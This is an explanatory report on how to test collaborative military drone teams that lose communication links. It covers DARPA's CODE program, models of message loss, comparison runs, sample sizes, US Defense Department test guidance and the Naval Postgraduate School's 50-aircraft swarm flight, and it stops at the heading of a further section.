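# Testing collaborative drone autonomy in communication-denied environments

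## Drone teams that lose their links, and what a trial must show

Collaborative drone autonomy is software that lets several uncrewed vehicles share information, divide tasks and adjust their plans with little or no human direction. Armed forces want it partly because drones usually take so many people to operate. Most current uncrewed aircraft need continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, with many analysts connected by data link, according to *CODE*, a page about a completed program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Six such aircraft need six crews and six working radio links. The Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program aimed to let one person supervise a whole group, and to keep the group useful when bandwidth ran short or communications failed.

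In a communication-denied environment, messages to the operator, between vehicles, or both do not get through for a meaningful time. The operator cannot follow the team then, so testers have to cut the links on purpose during a trial and afterwards reconstruct what each aircraft did and what information it had.

### What the links carry

A drone team consists of the vehicles, an operator at a control station, and the signals that connect them. Each vehicle carries sensors, a computer and radios. For small drones, according to Pilot Institute's *Lost Link Emergency Procedures*, the operator's uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink returns video and telemetry (readings such as position, speed and battery state). The vehicles also exchange messages with each other, often over a mesh network, in which any radio can pass on a message meant for another. Each aircraft works out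 its position from faint satellite navigation signals, usually GPS, which carry no messages for the team.

The operator link, the links between aircraft, and GPS can each fail while the others work. A ridge between the control station and the search area may block the operator link but leave the aircraft on the far side in good contact with each other. Two aircraft at opposite ends of a search area may both receive the station's signal but not each other's. A jammer tuned to the GPS frequencies blocks GPS but may not affect the radios.

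Each failure also removes something different. Losing the uplink stops new orders from reaching the team, while losing the downlink leaves the operator able to send commands but unable to see the results. When the links between vehicles fail, each aircraft still has its orders and can still determine its position, but it stops receiving updates on what the others have found, searched or claimed. When satellite navigation fails, the aircraft can still exchange messages, but the locations in those messages grow less accurate as the aircraft fall back on inertial sensors or cameras. Some combinations are worse than either failure alone. According to an operator's manual from the drone company DroneUp, the autopilot lands at once if GPS and the control link fail together, because the aircraft can no longer hold its position. It could not navigate home either.

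Drone teams can lose their links because of enemy action, accidental interference, terrain or distance. The US Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing (DoD, 2024) calls an environment contested when enemy activity disrupts, denies or deceives friendly systems, and congested when military and civilian systems crowd the radio spectrum and interfere by accident. *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* (Garcia Cegarra, Vanneaux and colleagues, 2026) treats intermittent connectivity, where links come and go during a mission, as the baseline for exploring drones, since obstacles and interference limit the range, frequency and reliability of their communication. The difficult case for a team is a partition, where it splits into groups that can exchange messages within themselves but not with each other.

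### Who decides when a link drops

When each aircraft has its own operator, an aircraft that loses its link follows a preprogrammed procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that these procedures vary by manufacturer and operator, which makes the aircraft harder for air traffic control to predict. In a NASA study of how controllers manage such flights, Fern et al. used three existing lost-link procedures from sources that included an MQ-9 flight manual and interviews with pilots. Two of the three sent the aircraft back to base along the same route. The Skydio 2 drone keeps following its subject for 30 seconds while it tries to reconnect, then flies to its home point or, if none is set, to the subject's last known location. All these procedures manage a single aircraft and make no provision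 for the work it leaves unfinished.

A central station can plan for a whole drone team as long as its links hold. Every aircraft reports to the station, where a computer or staff uses all the reports to plan and sends orders back. *Generalizing UxV Network Control Optimization with Disruption Tolerant Networking* (2026) describes five drones searching two areas, three in one group and two in the other, with one drone in the smaller group holding its position to relay traffic to a central unit. This was the fastest search in the paper's experiments, finding the target in 6 cycles compared with 8 for another network setting, but much of the traffic depended on one aircraft. If the path to a central planner breaks altogether, the aircraft are left with their last assignments and individual lost-link procedures, and the station cannot send them new plans.

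In a decentralized team, the aircraft make decisions among themselves. Each carries the planning software and its own world model, a stored picture of targets, threats, teammates and completed tasks. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes aircraft that shared information, planned together and divided up the mission's objectives. According to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost contact previously reverted to its last programmed mission, whereas a team running CODE is supposed to continue toward the mission's objectives and adapt as a group to new targets and threats.

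Decentralized control leaves several copies of the plan, which can diverge when messages stop. One remedy, used in *DORA* (2026), is for each drone to maintain an estimate of the information that every other drone currently has. The drones carry different detectors, so an observation that is useless to one may be enough for another to identify a target, and the method tries to get such observations to the capable teammate early. Another remedy is to keep the aircraft within radio range at all times, but *Path Planning Optimisation for SParse, AwaRe and Cooperative Networked Aerial Robot Teams* (2026) notes that this restricts movement and that allowing intermittent contact can improve the mission, with the aircraft still exchanging sensor data and updates when they meet. A tester therefore cannot count every broken link as a fault, because the break may have been planned.

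Losing the operator link also changes who has the authority to act. While the link works, CODE's aircraft recommend actions and a human supervisor approves or disapproves them. Once it fails, nobody can approve anything, and the team has only its delegated constraints, which are limits a human set beforehand. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes systems with a human in the loop (who must approve each decision), on the loop (who watches and intervenes when necessary) and out of the loop. A system may move between all three during one mission. The guidebook recommends testing the system with and without the human, testing the transitions, and including cases in which the design expects a human to step in and no human does.

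### Six aircraft and one search

An invented mission makes the difficulty concrete. A search area of 24 equal cells lies across a ridge, twelve cells on each side. Six aircraft search it, each taking five minutes per cell, and the hop from one cell to the next takes no time worth counting. The operator sets two constraints before takeoff: no aircraft may fly over a village in the pass through the ridge, and all must turn for home by minute 35. The trial has five things to find out:

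- whether the team divides its tasks well;
- whether it holds together as a group;
- whether its pictures of the world agree again after a separation;
- whether it respects its limits;
- whether anything happens that nobody foresaw.

At minute 0, all links work and the aircraft agree to search four cells each. Aircraft 1 to 3 are west of the ridge, and 4 to 6 are east of it. By minute 5 they have searched six cells in total, and the operator's screen shows all six.

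The operator link fails at minute 6, and the team carries on. At minute 8 the operator orders one more cell closed, on the eastern side, but the order reaches none of the aircraft. Aircraft 6 searches that cell between minutes 15 and 20, against the operator's wishes but within every limit it had received. To score this fairly, the trial needs a record of which orders reached which aircraft, and when.

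At minute 10 the links across the ridge fail as well, and the team splits into two groups of three aircraft. Twelve cells are recorded as done in all six world models, and six cells remain on each side. Neither group can tell whether the other is still searching or has crashed. If each group assumes the other is still searching, the search ends at minute 20 and no cell is searched twice, but a lost group would leave up to six cells unsearched. If each assumes the other has crashed and plans for all twelve remaining cells, each aircraft has four cells to search instead of two, the search runs to minute 30, and the team covers twelve cells twice. The better division of tasks depends on how often groups really do disappear, which the software cannot learn from silence.

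Suppose the designers chose a compromise in which each group finishes its own cells and, if it has heard nothing by minute 20, starts on the other group's. At minute 13, a western aircraft records a truck driving east toward the pass. At minute 18, an eastern aircraft records a truck coming out of it.

| Minute | Cells really searched | Record of aircraft 1–3 | Record of aircraft 4–6 | Operator's record |
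|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 15 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 28 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

At minute 20 the search is complete, but no aircraft's record shows it, so each group sets off across the ridge to search the area the other has already covered. Aircraft 5 keeps to the constraint and flies around the village, although the shortest route crosses it. This is a good test of the constraint because no operator can stop the aircraft.

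At minute 23 the two groups come within radio range near the ridge and reconnect. Six aircraft have each wasted three minutes of flight, or 18 aircraft-minutes in all. The groups met as a side effect of the compromise rule. Other teams deliberately search for each other, and *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. In the first, a searching robot finds the other groups, and their members then follow it. In the second, every robot moves and uses predictions to look for the rest. The second method temporarily split the team into more groups but still reconnected it faster, so counting the groups at one moment can misrepresent how well a team stays connected.

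Merging the lists of searched cells is easy, because a cell in either list has been searched. Merging the truck sightings is harder, because the times and places would fit either one truck seen twice or two trucks seen once each. If one group had also lost GPS, its position error could be larger than the distance needed to tell these cases apart. A mistake in merging the sightings would make the record either omit a truck or count one twice.

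Aircraft 3 and 4 both turn to check the truck at minute 24. Each receives the other's claim to the task and withdraws its own, then finds the task unclaimed and claims it again. They repeat this for four minutes, even though both are following their rules correctly. Engineers call this emergent behavior, a group pattern that nobody programmed into any single vehicle.

The operator link returns at minute 28. The order to close the eastern cell arrives twenty minutes late, the operator sends aircraft 3 to look at the truck, and all six aircraft turn for home before minute 35.

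### Why a good demonstration is not enough

That flight does not show how much of the result came from the collaborative software and how much from an adequate plan made on the ground. The team searched every cell, found a truck, left the village alone and brought all its aircraft home, with the operator cut off for 22 minutes, and visitors who watched would probably call it a success. But six aircraft with no radios, each flying a fixed route over its own four cells, would also have finished the search at minute 20.

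One good run in a demonstration is enough to establish that a drone team can do something, but not how often it will or under what conditions it will fail. The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* describes demonstrations as evaluations of whether a prototype can do what its developers built it to do. The glossary in the National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) describes advanced technology demonstrations as showing a technology's maturity and potential at relatively low cost, using informal processes. According to a 2016 National Defense Industrial Association briefing, demonstrations "recreate known truth", whereas an experiment that tests a hypothesis can prove an if-then statement wrong. The closing CODE demonstration, for instance, consisted of four runs on stand-in aircraft with about a tenth of the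 speed and performance of the intended ones. A defect that spoils one mission in ten has about a two-in-three chance of staying hidden through four runs (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

A developmental test compares a system or its parts with requirements and specifications while the design can still change. Because testers control the conditions, it is well suited to finding out why a team behaves as it does. For example, they could fly the invented mission again with a partition of five minutes instead of thirteen, or with the compromise rule switched off, and see which change removes the wasted flying. But the test can miss problems the specification doesn't cover, such as two aircraft failing to settle on a plan for a truck. To find such problems, DoD adds what it calls experimentation test and evaluation, which aims to reveal unknowns rather than confirm specifications. The same guidebook recommends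 stand-in aircraft for early work but cautions that they may not be similar enough to the final aircraft for the results to apply.

An operational test puts a production-representative system in the hands of typical military users under realistic combat conditions, which DoD says include deliberate interference with wireless signals. Soldiers or sailors with ordinary training run the control station, without help from the engineers who know how to avoid the system's faults. US programs follow a fixed order of testing. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* places developmental testing before Milestone C, the decision that opens low-rate production, and operational testing before the decision on full-rate production. A prototype that moves into a major program still has to go through both, even if it did well in its demonstration.

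In a companion manual, DoD (2024) also requires operational testers of autonomous systems to document unexpected outcomes, characterize emergent behavior, and gather evidence of performance across the full operating space. For a drone team, that space includes every combination of broken links it may plausibly meet, and covering it all would probably exceed any test budget. According to the 2025 guidebook, complete testing before fielding is often impossible, and many of the most serious failures occur very rarely. The guidebook therefore replaces separate developmental and operational phases with evaluation that continues after the system enters service.

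## Choosing link conditions, comparisons and the number of runs

A test team has to pick a few link conditions and fly each one often enough to learn from it. "Communications denied" is too vague a condition, because two teams could both claim to have tested it after running quite different tests. A repeatable description for the six-aircraft search across the ridge could specify that the operator link is dead in both directions from minute 6 to minute 28, no message passes between aircraft 1–3 and aircraft 4–6 from minute 10 to minute 23, all other links lose a quarter of their messages, and GPS works throughout.

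### Which links, for how long, and with or without GPS

Each direction of radio communication is a separate link, so six aircraft have 30 links among themselves, since each sends to five others, and another 12 to and from the operator. A jammer close to one aircraft can stop it from receiving but leave it able to transmit. Its teammates then receive its claims to tasks, but it receives none of theirs.

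The plan also has to specify which kinds of message can be lost. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) simulates robots that announce their next move to avoid collisions, and those announcements always arrive. That is reasonable in a benchmark about dividing tasks, but a real team that sends these announcements over the jammed radio would lose them along with the task messages.

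How long an outage should last depends on when the team acts on lost contact. The search team waits until minute 20, so if a partition begins at minute 10, a nine-minute one ends before either group acts on the silence and an eleven-minute one ends after. A tester would learn more from these two lengths than from cuts of two and five minutes, which both end before minute 20. DoD's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends automated searches in simulation for such boundaries, where a small change in conditions sharply changes the result, and suggests using the searches to decide what to test live.

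Trials should cut GPS separately from the radios. Suppose a search takes 20 minutes with everything working, 26 with the radios cut, 22 with GPS cut, and 35 with both cut. If the two delays simply added up, the search with both cut would take 28 minutes. The other seven minutes come from the combination, perhaps because aircraft without an accurate position miss an agreed meeting point. A trial that compared only "everything working" with "everything cut" would show a 15-minute delay, but not how much came from each loss or from their combination. Separate results also remain useful when the mission changes. The guidebook gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that was designed around GPS for a low-intensity conflict and later has to work where GPS is denied. Cutting the operator link separately as well doubles the number of conditions from four to eight.

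Testers can impose a link condition by having the software on each aircraft discard messages according to a rule, or by jamming the radios. A discard rule is easy to repeat, while jamming includes physical effects that the rule leaves out. DoD recommends giving testers an interface for injecting faults during a run, but cautions that injected faults may not capture the full complexity of a real environment.

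### Three models of a poor link

Independent (Bernoulli) loss is the simplest rule: every message has the same chance of being lost, whatever happened to the one before it. At 25% loss, a lost message is followed by another loss a quarter of the time, so a run of losses lasts 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.3 messages on average. If the software sends every message three times, at least one copy will nearly always get through.

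Real interference often blocks several messages in a row, whether it comes from a hill, a jammer or the aircraft's own banked wing. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this by giving each link a good state and a bad state and making it tend to stay in its current one. In Lott and Honary's version, a good link delivers every message and a bad link delivers none. The link's behavior depends on two numbers, the long-run loss rate p and the correlation ρ between its states at consecutive messages. A bad link stays bad at the next message with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)p, and a good link stays good with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)p.

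With p = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.95. A bad spell then lasts 1/(1 − 0.85) = 6.7 messages on average, and a good spell lasts 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The link is therefore bad for 6.7 messages in every 26.7, or 25%, which matches p. Setting ρ to zero gives independent loss.

| At a loss rate of 25% | Independent loss | Burst loss, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average run of lost messages | 1.3 | 6.7 |
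| Average run of delivered messages | 4 | 20 |
| Chance of losing three copies sent in a row | 1.6% | 18% |
| Chance that a run of losses reaches ten messages | 1 in 260,000 | 23% |

A test report that gives only "25% packet loss" omits how bursty the loss is, which determines whether repeating a message helps. Bursts also make runs differ more from one another. Over 200 messages on one link, the share actually lost typically differs from 25% by about 3 percentage points under independent loss and about 9 under burst loss. Testers should log the actual loss rate on each link, as Lott and Honary did in their simulator, and report it beside the intended rate.

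The burst model can make a comparison unfair when two kinds of software send messages at different rates, because it updates the link's state once per message. A team that sends one message a second has bad spells of about seven seconds, while a team that sends one every ten seconds has bad spells of over a minute. A jammer's pulse lasts equally long for both, so it is fairer to set the length of good and bad spells in seconds rather than messages.

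In both of these models, the loss rate stays the same wherever the aircraft fly. In the benchmark's version of Rayleigh fading, it depends on distance. The average signal power falls with the cube of the distance, and reflections that reinforce or cancel one another make each message stronger or weaker than that average. A message arrives if its power reaches the receiver's threshold. The resulting loss rate is 1 − exp(−(d/D)³), where d is the distance and D is the distance at which the average power equals the threshold. For one setting in the benchmark's small simulated arena, D is about 23 meters, which gives a loss of about 1% at 5 meters, 8% at 10 and 50% at 20. An aircraft that moves halfway between two others to act as a relay therefore gets more messages through. A test that uses only the other two models cannot reward a team for regrouping, because moving does not reduce losses in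 them.

Lott and Honary tested eight levels of severity for each of three models (independent loss, burst loss and fading), plus full links, for 25 conditions in all. Loss rates in the independent and burst models ran from 5% to 70%. They did not match the fading levels to those rates, so the results show how a method declines as fading worsens, but a fading level can't be compared with the same-numbered level of another model.

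Random loss on separate links will almost never partition a team. In the search, 18 one-way links cross the ridge. If each is down a quarter of the time, independently of the others, all 18 are down together only about one moment in 69 billion (0.25¹⁸). The bad spells also last only seven seconds at one message a second, far too short to represent a 13-minute partition. Testers therefore have to schedule the partition or let distance and terrain produce it. A schedule gives every run the same outage, but for a test of reconnection, distance and terrain should produce the outage so that the team can shorten it by how it flies.

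### What to compare a run with

A search time of 26 minutes with the radios cut is hard to interpret without comparison runs. Running the same scenario with full links shows how much of that time is due to the broken links. Running it with a simulated central planner that has complete information, including every aircraft's true position and every finished task, shows what the best available plan would have achieved. Running it with aircraft that do not cooperate at all shows how well the team could have done without the software under test.

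To continue with the invented figures, suppose the search takes the all-knowing planner 18 minutes, the team with full links 20, the team with its radios cut 26, and uncooperative aircraft 40. Deciding separately adds two minutes, which no better radio would recover, and losing the radios adds another six. Cooperation saves 20 minutes with full links and 14 without them, so the team keeps 70% of the benefit when its radios are cut. If the uncooperative aircraft had needed only 27 minutes, the team's 26 minutes would be much less impressive, because cooperation would save one minute without radios, compared with seven with full links.

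Testers can easily make the non-cooperating comparison too weak. In the ridge search, fixed routes agreed before takeoff are as fast as any planner. Even if the aircraft don't divide the cells beforehand, cooperation may add less than it seems to. Each aircraft has time to search seven cells by minute 35. If all six pick their cells at random and never hear from each other, together they cover about 21 of the 24 on average (all six miss a given cell with probability (17/24)⁶ ≈ 0.13). A cut-off team that reports 21 cells searched has therefore done no better than chance. The fairest comparison is probably the best plan that a competent staff could load before takeoff.

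The central planner can produce a poor plan even with full knowledge. If it solves the routing problem only approximately, it may perform worse than the team whose performance it is supposed to set an upper limit for, so testers should check it on cases small enough to solve exactly. DoD also suggests measuring autonomous systems against the proficiency standards set for human operators, though it notes that relevant standards may not exist.

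Testers also have to say whether they adjusted the software for the poor link. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, varied how many future tasks a robot may claim at once. For one allocation method, total travel was lowest with a limit of 12 tasks on full links and a limit of two at 25% independent loss. Keeping the limit at 12 on the poor link led to 14.4% more travel than lowering it to two. Testing with either the usual or adjusted settings is legitimate. The usual settings show what happens when the links fail without warning, while adjusted settings show the best the method can do on a link known to be poor. Testers who adjust the settings should do so on different scenarios from those they use for scoring. Lott and Honary chose settings on 270 scenarios and measured the extra travel on the other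 30, rotating the groups until every scenario had been used for testing.

### Reusing the same scenario

Some searches are easy because the targets happen to be near the takeoff point. If the runs with full links include more of these searches than the runs without, the links will seem to matter more than they do. A paired design removes this bias by running each scenario, with the same targets and starting positions, under every condition and comparing the results within each scenario. In their study of bundle lengths, Lott and Honary reused each of 300 scenarios for three allocation methods, six settings and two link conditions, for a total of 10,800 runs.

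Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. If run times have a standard deviation σ under each condition, and the two times for a scenario have a correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r). If σ is five minutes and a tester wants to estimate the average difference to within one minute at 95% confidence, the test needs about 190 runs per condition with different scenarios for each condition, but only about 50 with the same scenarios and a correlation of 0.75.

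When results are recorded only as success or failure, only the scenarios where the outcomes differ between the two conditions provide evidence of a difference. Suppose a team is tested in 20 scenarios, each with and without links. It succeeds both times in 12, fails both times in two, and succeeds only with links in six. If the links made no difference, a split as lopsided as six to none would occur about 3% of the time. A split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, so a single scenario going the other way removes most of the evidence.

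Live trials can only approximate identical conditions, because wind, light and batteries change between flights and crews learn. Flying the two versions of a scenario close together in time limits these changes, and tossing a coin for which goes first keeps a rising wind from always counting against the same condition. In simulation, reusing the random generator's seed does not guarantee the same message losses, because software that sends more messages uses up the random draws faster. A loss schedule fixed in clock time avoids this problem.

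Any paired comparison needs to account for failed runs. In one part of their benchmark, Lott and Honary compared the route quality of five methods on the 68 of 100 scenarios in which all five settled on a stable plan. This made the comparison of routes fair but left out every scenario in which a method failed, so they also reported the counts of stable plans over all the trials. A drone trial that averages search time over completed missions should likewise report how many missions it did not complete.

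Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Comparing six methods in pairs takes 15 tests. If those tests were independent and used the usual 5% level, there would be a 54% chance of at least one spurious difference. Lott and Honary tightened their thresholds to allow for this. A test team with eight link conditions should do the same, or name in advance the one or two comparisons that matter most.

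### How many runs

CODE's closing demonstration had four runs. If a team's true success rate is s, the chance that it succeeds in all four runs is s⁴, which is below 5% when s is under 0.47. Four successes in four runs therefore support a claim of at least 47% at one-sided 95% confidence. The true rate may well be far higher, but four runs are too few to show it. For n runs without a failure, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n).

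| Runs, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to rare violations. If no aircraft enters a forbidden area in 60 runs, the true rate could still be about 4.9% per run. When there are no violations, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit. To support a claim that the rate is below 5%, a team needs 59 runs if it has no violations and 93 if it has one.

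These figures assume that every run gave the team a chance to fail. If the shortest route crossed the village in only 15 of the 60 runs, the other 45 provide little evidence about whether the aircraft would have respected the limit when breaking it would have shortened the route. The bound for the 15 relevant runs is about 18%. Testers should therefore count how often a constraint ruled out what the aircraft would otherwise have done.

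The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of aircraft, because aircraft in the same run are not independent. They share the weather, the target layout, the software and the lost messages, and each acts on what the others send, so one bad message can mislead all of them. Counting four successful runs with six aircraft each as 24 successes would raise the supported success rate from 47% to 88%. If the aircraft in a run always succeed or fail together, however, the 24 results contain no more information than four. At an intermediate correlation of 0.5 within each run, they are worth about seven independent results (24 divided by 1 + 5 × 0.5). Lott and Honary use the scenario as the unit for this reason. Their main campaign has 112,500 simulations, but each comparison under a given link condition uses 500 scenarios. Counting aircraft is reasonable for independent events, such as a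 motor wearing out.

A bound also applies only to the kind of mission the runs represent. Sixty runs without a failure at 25% loss do not establish how the system performs at 50%. DoD's guidebook notes that repeating one set of conditions shows how much the system varies under those conditions, but not how it behaves under others. It estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Designed experiments help spread the runs across them. For instance, four factors with three levels each, such as operator link, loss between aircraft, length of partition and GPS quality, make 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen runs are enough to pair every level of each factor once with every level of every other factor. These runs may expose a fault that needs two conditions together, but one run per combination is too few to estimate how often the fault occurs.

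DoD alternates between simulation and live testing. Testers first run large batches of simulations, drop the conditions where the system is sure to succeed or fail, and use the expensive live runs where the result is in doubt. If live results contradict the simulation, they correct the model and run the batch again. This finds faults efficiently but makes the live failure rate hard to interpret, because the testers picked the missions for being difficult. Testers who also want to state a success rate need a separate set of runs drawn to match the missions they expect.

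The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. If the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, four live successes give a 95% probability that the true rate exceeds 55%. Counting 20 successful simulations as equal to live runs raises that threshold from 55% to 89%, which is too high if the simulated radios work better than the real ones. Runs with an older version of the software can also mislead if a later fix changed how the aircraft share tasks, because the team now behaves differently.

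### What US guidance asks for

The US Defense Department has issued binding rules for operational testing and advice for developmental testing. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, manuals set out what programs must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect on December 9, 2024. The guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025 and says it is "not a directive."

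Under the DoD manual, test agencies must define their own criteria for when testing is adequate. The manual's examples concern data, such as how far the test cases differ from the training cases and how closely they match the real operating environment. Agencies must base the scope of testing on a risk assessment, automate tests as far as possible, and combine live systems with simulation to explore degraded states safely. They must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. For a drone team, the natural equivalent is a reserved set of scenarios and link schedules that nobody has used to tune the software.

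Neither the manual nor the guidebook's chapters on test coverage and statistical design set a number of runs or a confidence level, although the chapters say that DoD regulations require scientific test design and call for testable hypotheses and quantified uncertainty. DoD's advice on testing failures lists network failures and slow responses among the conditions to create on purpose, and tells testers to check that the system recovers or degrades in a controlled way. That advice does not specify how long a network failure should last or how its losses should cluster. A program can therefore follow the guidance with four runs or four hundred, and a reader has to look in the test plan for the link model and the sample size.

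A separate guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for early testing of emergent behavior, how well people and machines work together, and whether users trust the system to the right degree. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the guidebook to February 27, 2025, and lists an April 2026 change to the instruction that governs the department's acquisition pathways. *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), issued under the department's newer name, the Department of War, added rules for developmental testing against cyber threats from February 25, 2026. Two months earlier, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, had concluded that the department still needed to update its test policies to support its modernization plans.

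The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature. Its procedures therefore would not cover cooperation that a drone team learned by trial and error in simulation, and the team's testers would have to justify their own procedures.

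## Flying many aircraft at once: Perdix and the academy swarm competition

A run with 50 aircraft counts as one run, but takes far more work to launch than a run with six. Between 2015 and 2017, three US projects raised the number of drones flying together from a handful to about a hundred. The published accounts explain what such flights require of crews, airspace and radio networks, but don't describe any tests in which links were deliberately cut. They are good evidence about scale, but provide some evidence about poor communications only where the network had trouble on its own.

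*Flight Demonstrations of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarming Concepts*, by Bamberger, Watson and colleagues, describes experiments from 2001 through 2005 in which small drones cooperated with no human in the loop. Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016) report in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* that earlier fixed-wing teams usually had two to five aircraft. Their laboratory, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, flew 12 together in April 2015 and 20 in May, according to the school's *ARSENL Breaks Previous Records, Flies 20 Autonomous UAVs*. It reached 30 in July and 50 on August 27, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015).

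### Fifty aircraft on one battery charge

The school flew the Zephyr II, a foam aircraft with a 1.45-meter wingspan. The school's engineers built it from hobby parts, aiming for $1,000 or less apiece. It flies for about 50 minutes on a charge, and the whole timetable depended on that limit. To have 50 aircraft in the air together, the first must circle while the crew launches the other 49. At one launch a minute, the first aircraft's battery would be nearly empty when the last one took off.

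Chung and colleagues therefore needed an average of 30 to 45 seconds between launches. Their electric launcher could launch an aircraft nearly every three seconds, but the crew had to check each one's status first, and the actual average was 33.5 seconds. Launching all 50 took just over 28 minutes, and they then flew together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds. By then the first aircraft had used about 38 minutes of its charge and still had to land. The 13-minute partition in the ridge search was longer than the time the whole fleet spent in the air together.

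Preparation took much longer than the flight. For each aircraft, technicians inspected the airframe, tested the control surfaces and radios, checked the settings, calibrated the sensors and installed the batteries. At 20 minutes per aircraft, one crew would have needed more than 16 hours to prepare 50. The school cut the checks to under 10 minutes and ran three stations in parallel, which reduced the total to nearly four hours.

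To keep the aircraft apart, the planners divided the airspace into two side-by-side stacks of 25 and assigned each aircraft its own altitude within its stack. The altitudes were 15 meters apart to allow for GPS errors, so each stack was 360 meters from bottom to top. An aircraft could stay in its slot without receiving any messages from the others. The fixed slots also made it easier to avoid collisions in this flight, and the paper leaves collision avoidance to future work.

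Two people ran the swarm, one giving orders to groups of aircraft and the other watching their health. In the school's earlier flights, operators using conventional displays had become overloaded with more than five or six aircraft. Each aircraft carried two extra radios for debugging and emergencies, one for manual flight and one for direct contact with its autopilot. When the fifth aircraft to launch began to behave oddly, the team took it out of the stack under manual control, landed it, and launched a 51st aircraft to bring the number back to 50.

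A safety pilot can fly only one aircraft by hand at a time, so the other 49 have to stay safe unattended. Fixed altitudes, preset failsafe locations and a geofence (a boundary that the autopilot enforces) help with that. If testers cut the links on purpose, the override radio has to keep working. Software that discards messages on the team's Wi-Fi network would not affect that radio, but a jammer covering a wider band might.

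The aircraft landed one after another at the same spot, where a crew collected them and switched them off. Recovery matters more in a communication-denied trial than in an ordinary one, because an aircraft that has lost contact may hold the only record of the information it had. Pommer (2021), in a thesis at the same school, warns that lost vehicles and noisy links can destroy mission data, and proposes distributing the logs. But if the network splits, aircraft in one part can't copy their logs to the other until the links return.

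### Planning for aircraft that drop out

Suppose each of 50 aircraft is ready to fly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 are ready is then 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, so a test that required those particular 50 would be called off more than nine times in ten. For 103 aircraft, the chance that all are ready is about 0.5%.

Spares solve most of this problem. Preparing 55 aircraft gives a 94% chance that at least 50 are ready, and preparing 56 gives 98%. The school expected worse odds and prepared four aircraft for every three it wanted to fly, 68 in all. If each aircraft had only a 75% chance of being ready, preparing 68 would give roughly a two-in-three chance of having at least 50. Spares help much less when faults are not independent, since a bad software update, for example, would ground the spares too.

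Dropouts can also bias a comparison. If 50 aircraft fly a search with full links and 46 fly it with the links cut, the second search may be slower only because it has four fewer aircraft. The testers could plan for 45 in both runs and keep any others on the ground. But an aircraft that fails after takeoff should still be counted, because losing contact may have caused the failure.

### Fifty radios on one network

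All the Zephyrs shared one Wi-Fi network. Each aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second and its status twice a second, so 50 aircraft sent a total of 600 messages a second. A team of 50 has 2,450 one-way links between aircraft, compared with 30 in the six-aircraft search.

Chung and colleagues logged how many position messages each aircraft received every second from each of the others. Before the first launch, with all the aircraft on the ground, six to ten of the ten messages sent each second arrived between most pairs, a loss of up to 40%. After 25 launches, almost no messages passed between the aircraft in the air and those still waiting to launch, although each airborne aircraft had raised its transmitting power tenfold on takeoff. Once all 50 were flying, messages passed between the two stacks at a lower rate than within each stack, and the experimenters suspected that distance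 was the reason.

This near-partition was unplanned. Testers who create one deliberately need to know the network's ordinary message loss first. If the software discards 25% of messages on a network that already loses 20%, the total loss is 40% (1 − 0.75 × 0.80).

The aircraft demonstrated leader-follower flight, in which they keep a set position relative to a leader. Each aircraft separately chose the highest member of its group as leader, using its own information about the swarm. With full information, they all choose the same leader. An aircraft that has heard nothing from the highest member will follow the second highest, and the group then has two leaders.

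Short gaps in the messages should do little harm, because the software estimates where each teammate has gone since its last report. But at the Zephyr's cruising speed of 18 meters per second, a leader travels 90 meters in five seconds without a report, and the estimate will be wrong if the leader has turned during that time.

The experimenters averaged the distance between each follower's intended and actual positions during part of a 20-aircraft formation flight. They reported this error separately from the message rates, with no matching flight on better or worse links, so the flight can't show how much message loss the formation could tolerate.

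Davis, Chung and colleagues (2016) addressed the communication problem in *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments*. They argued that poor links had held back behaviors that need a lot of deliberate coordination. Their two algorithms use consensus methods, through which the aircraft agree on shared data, to pass information reliably through a large swarm. They tested the algorithms in simulation and in live flight.

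### A hundred drones from three fighter jets

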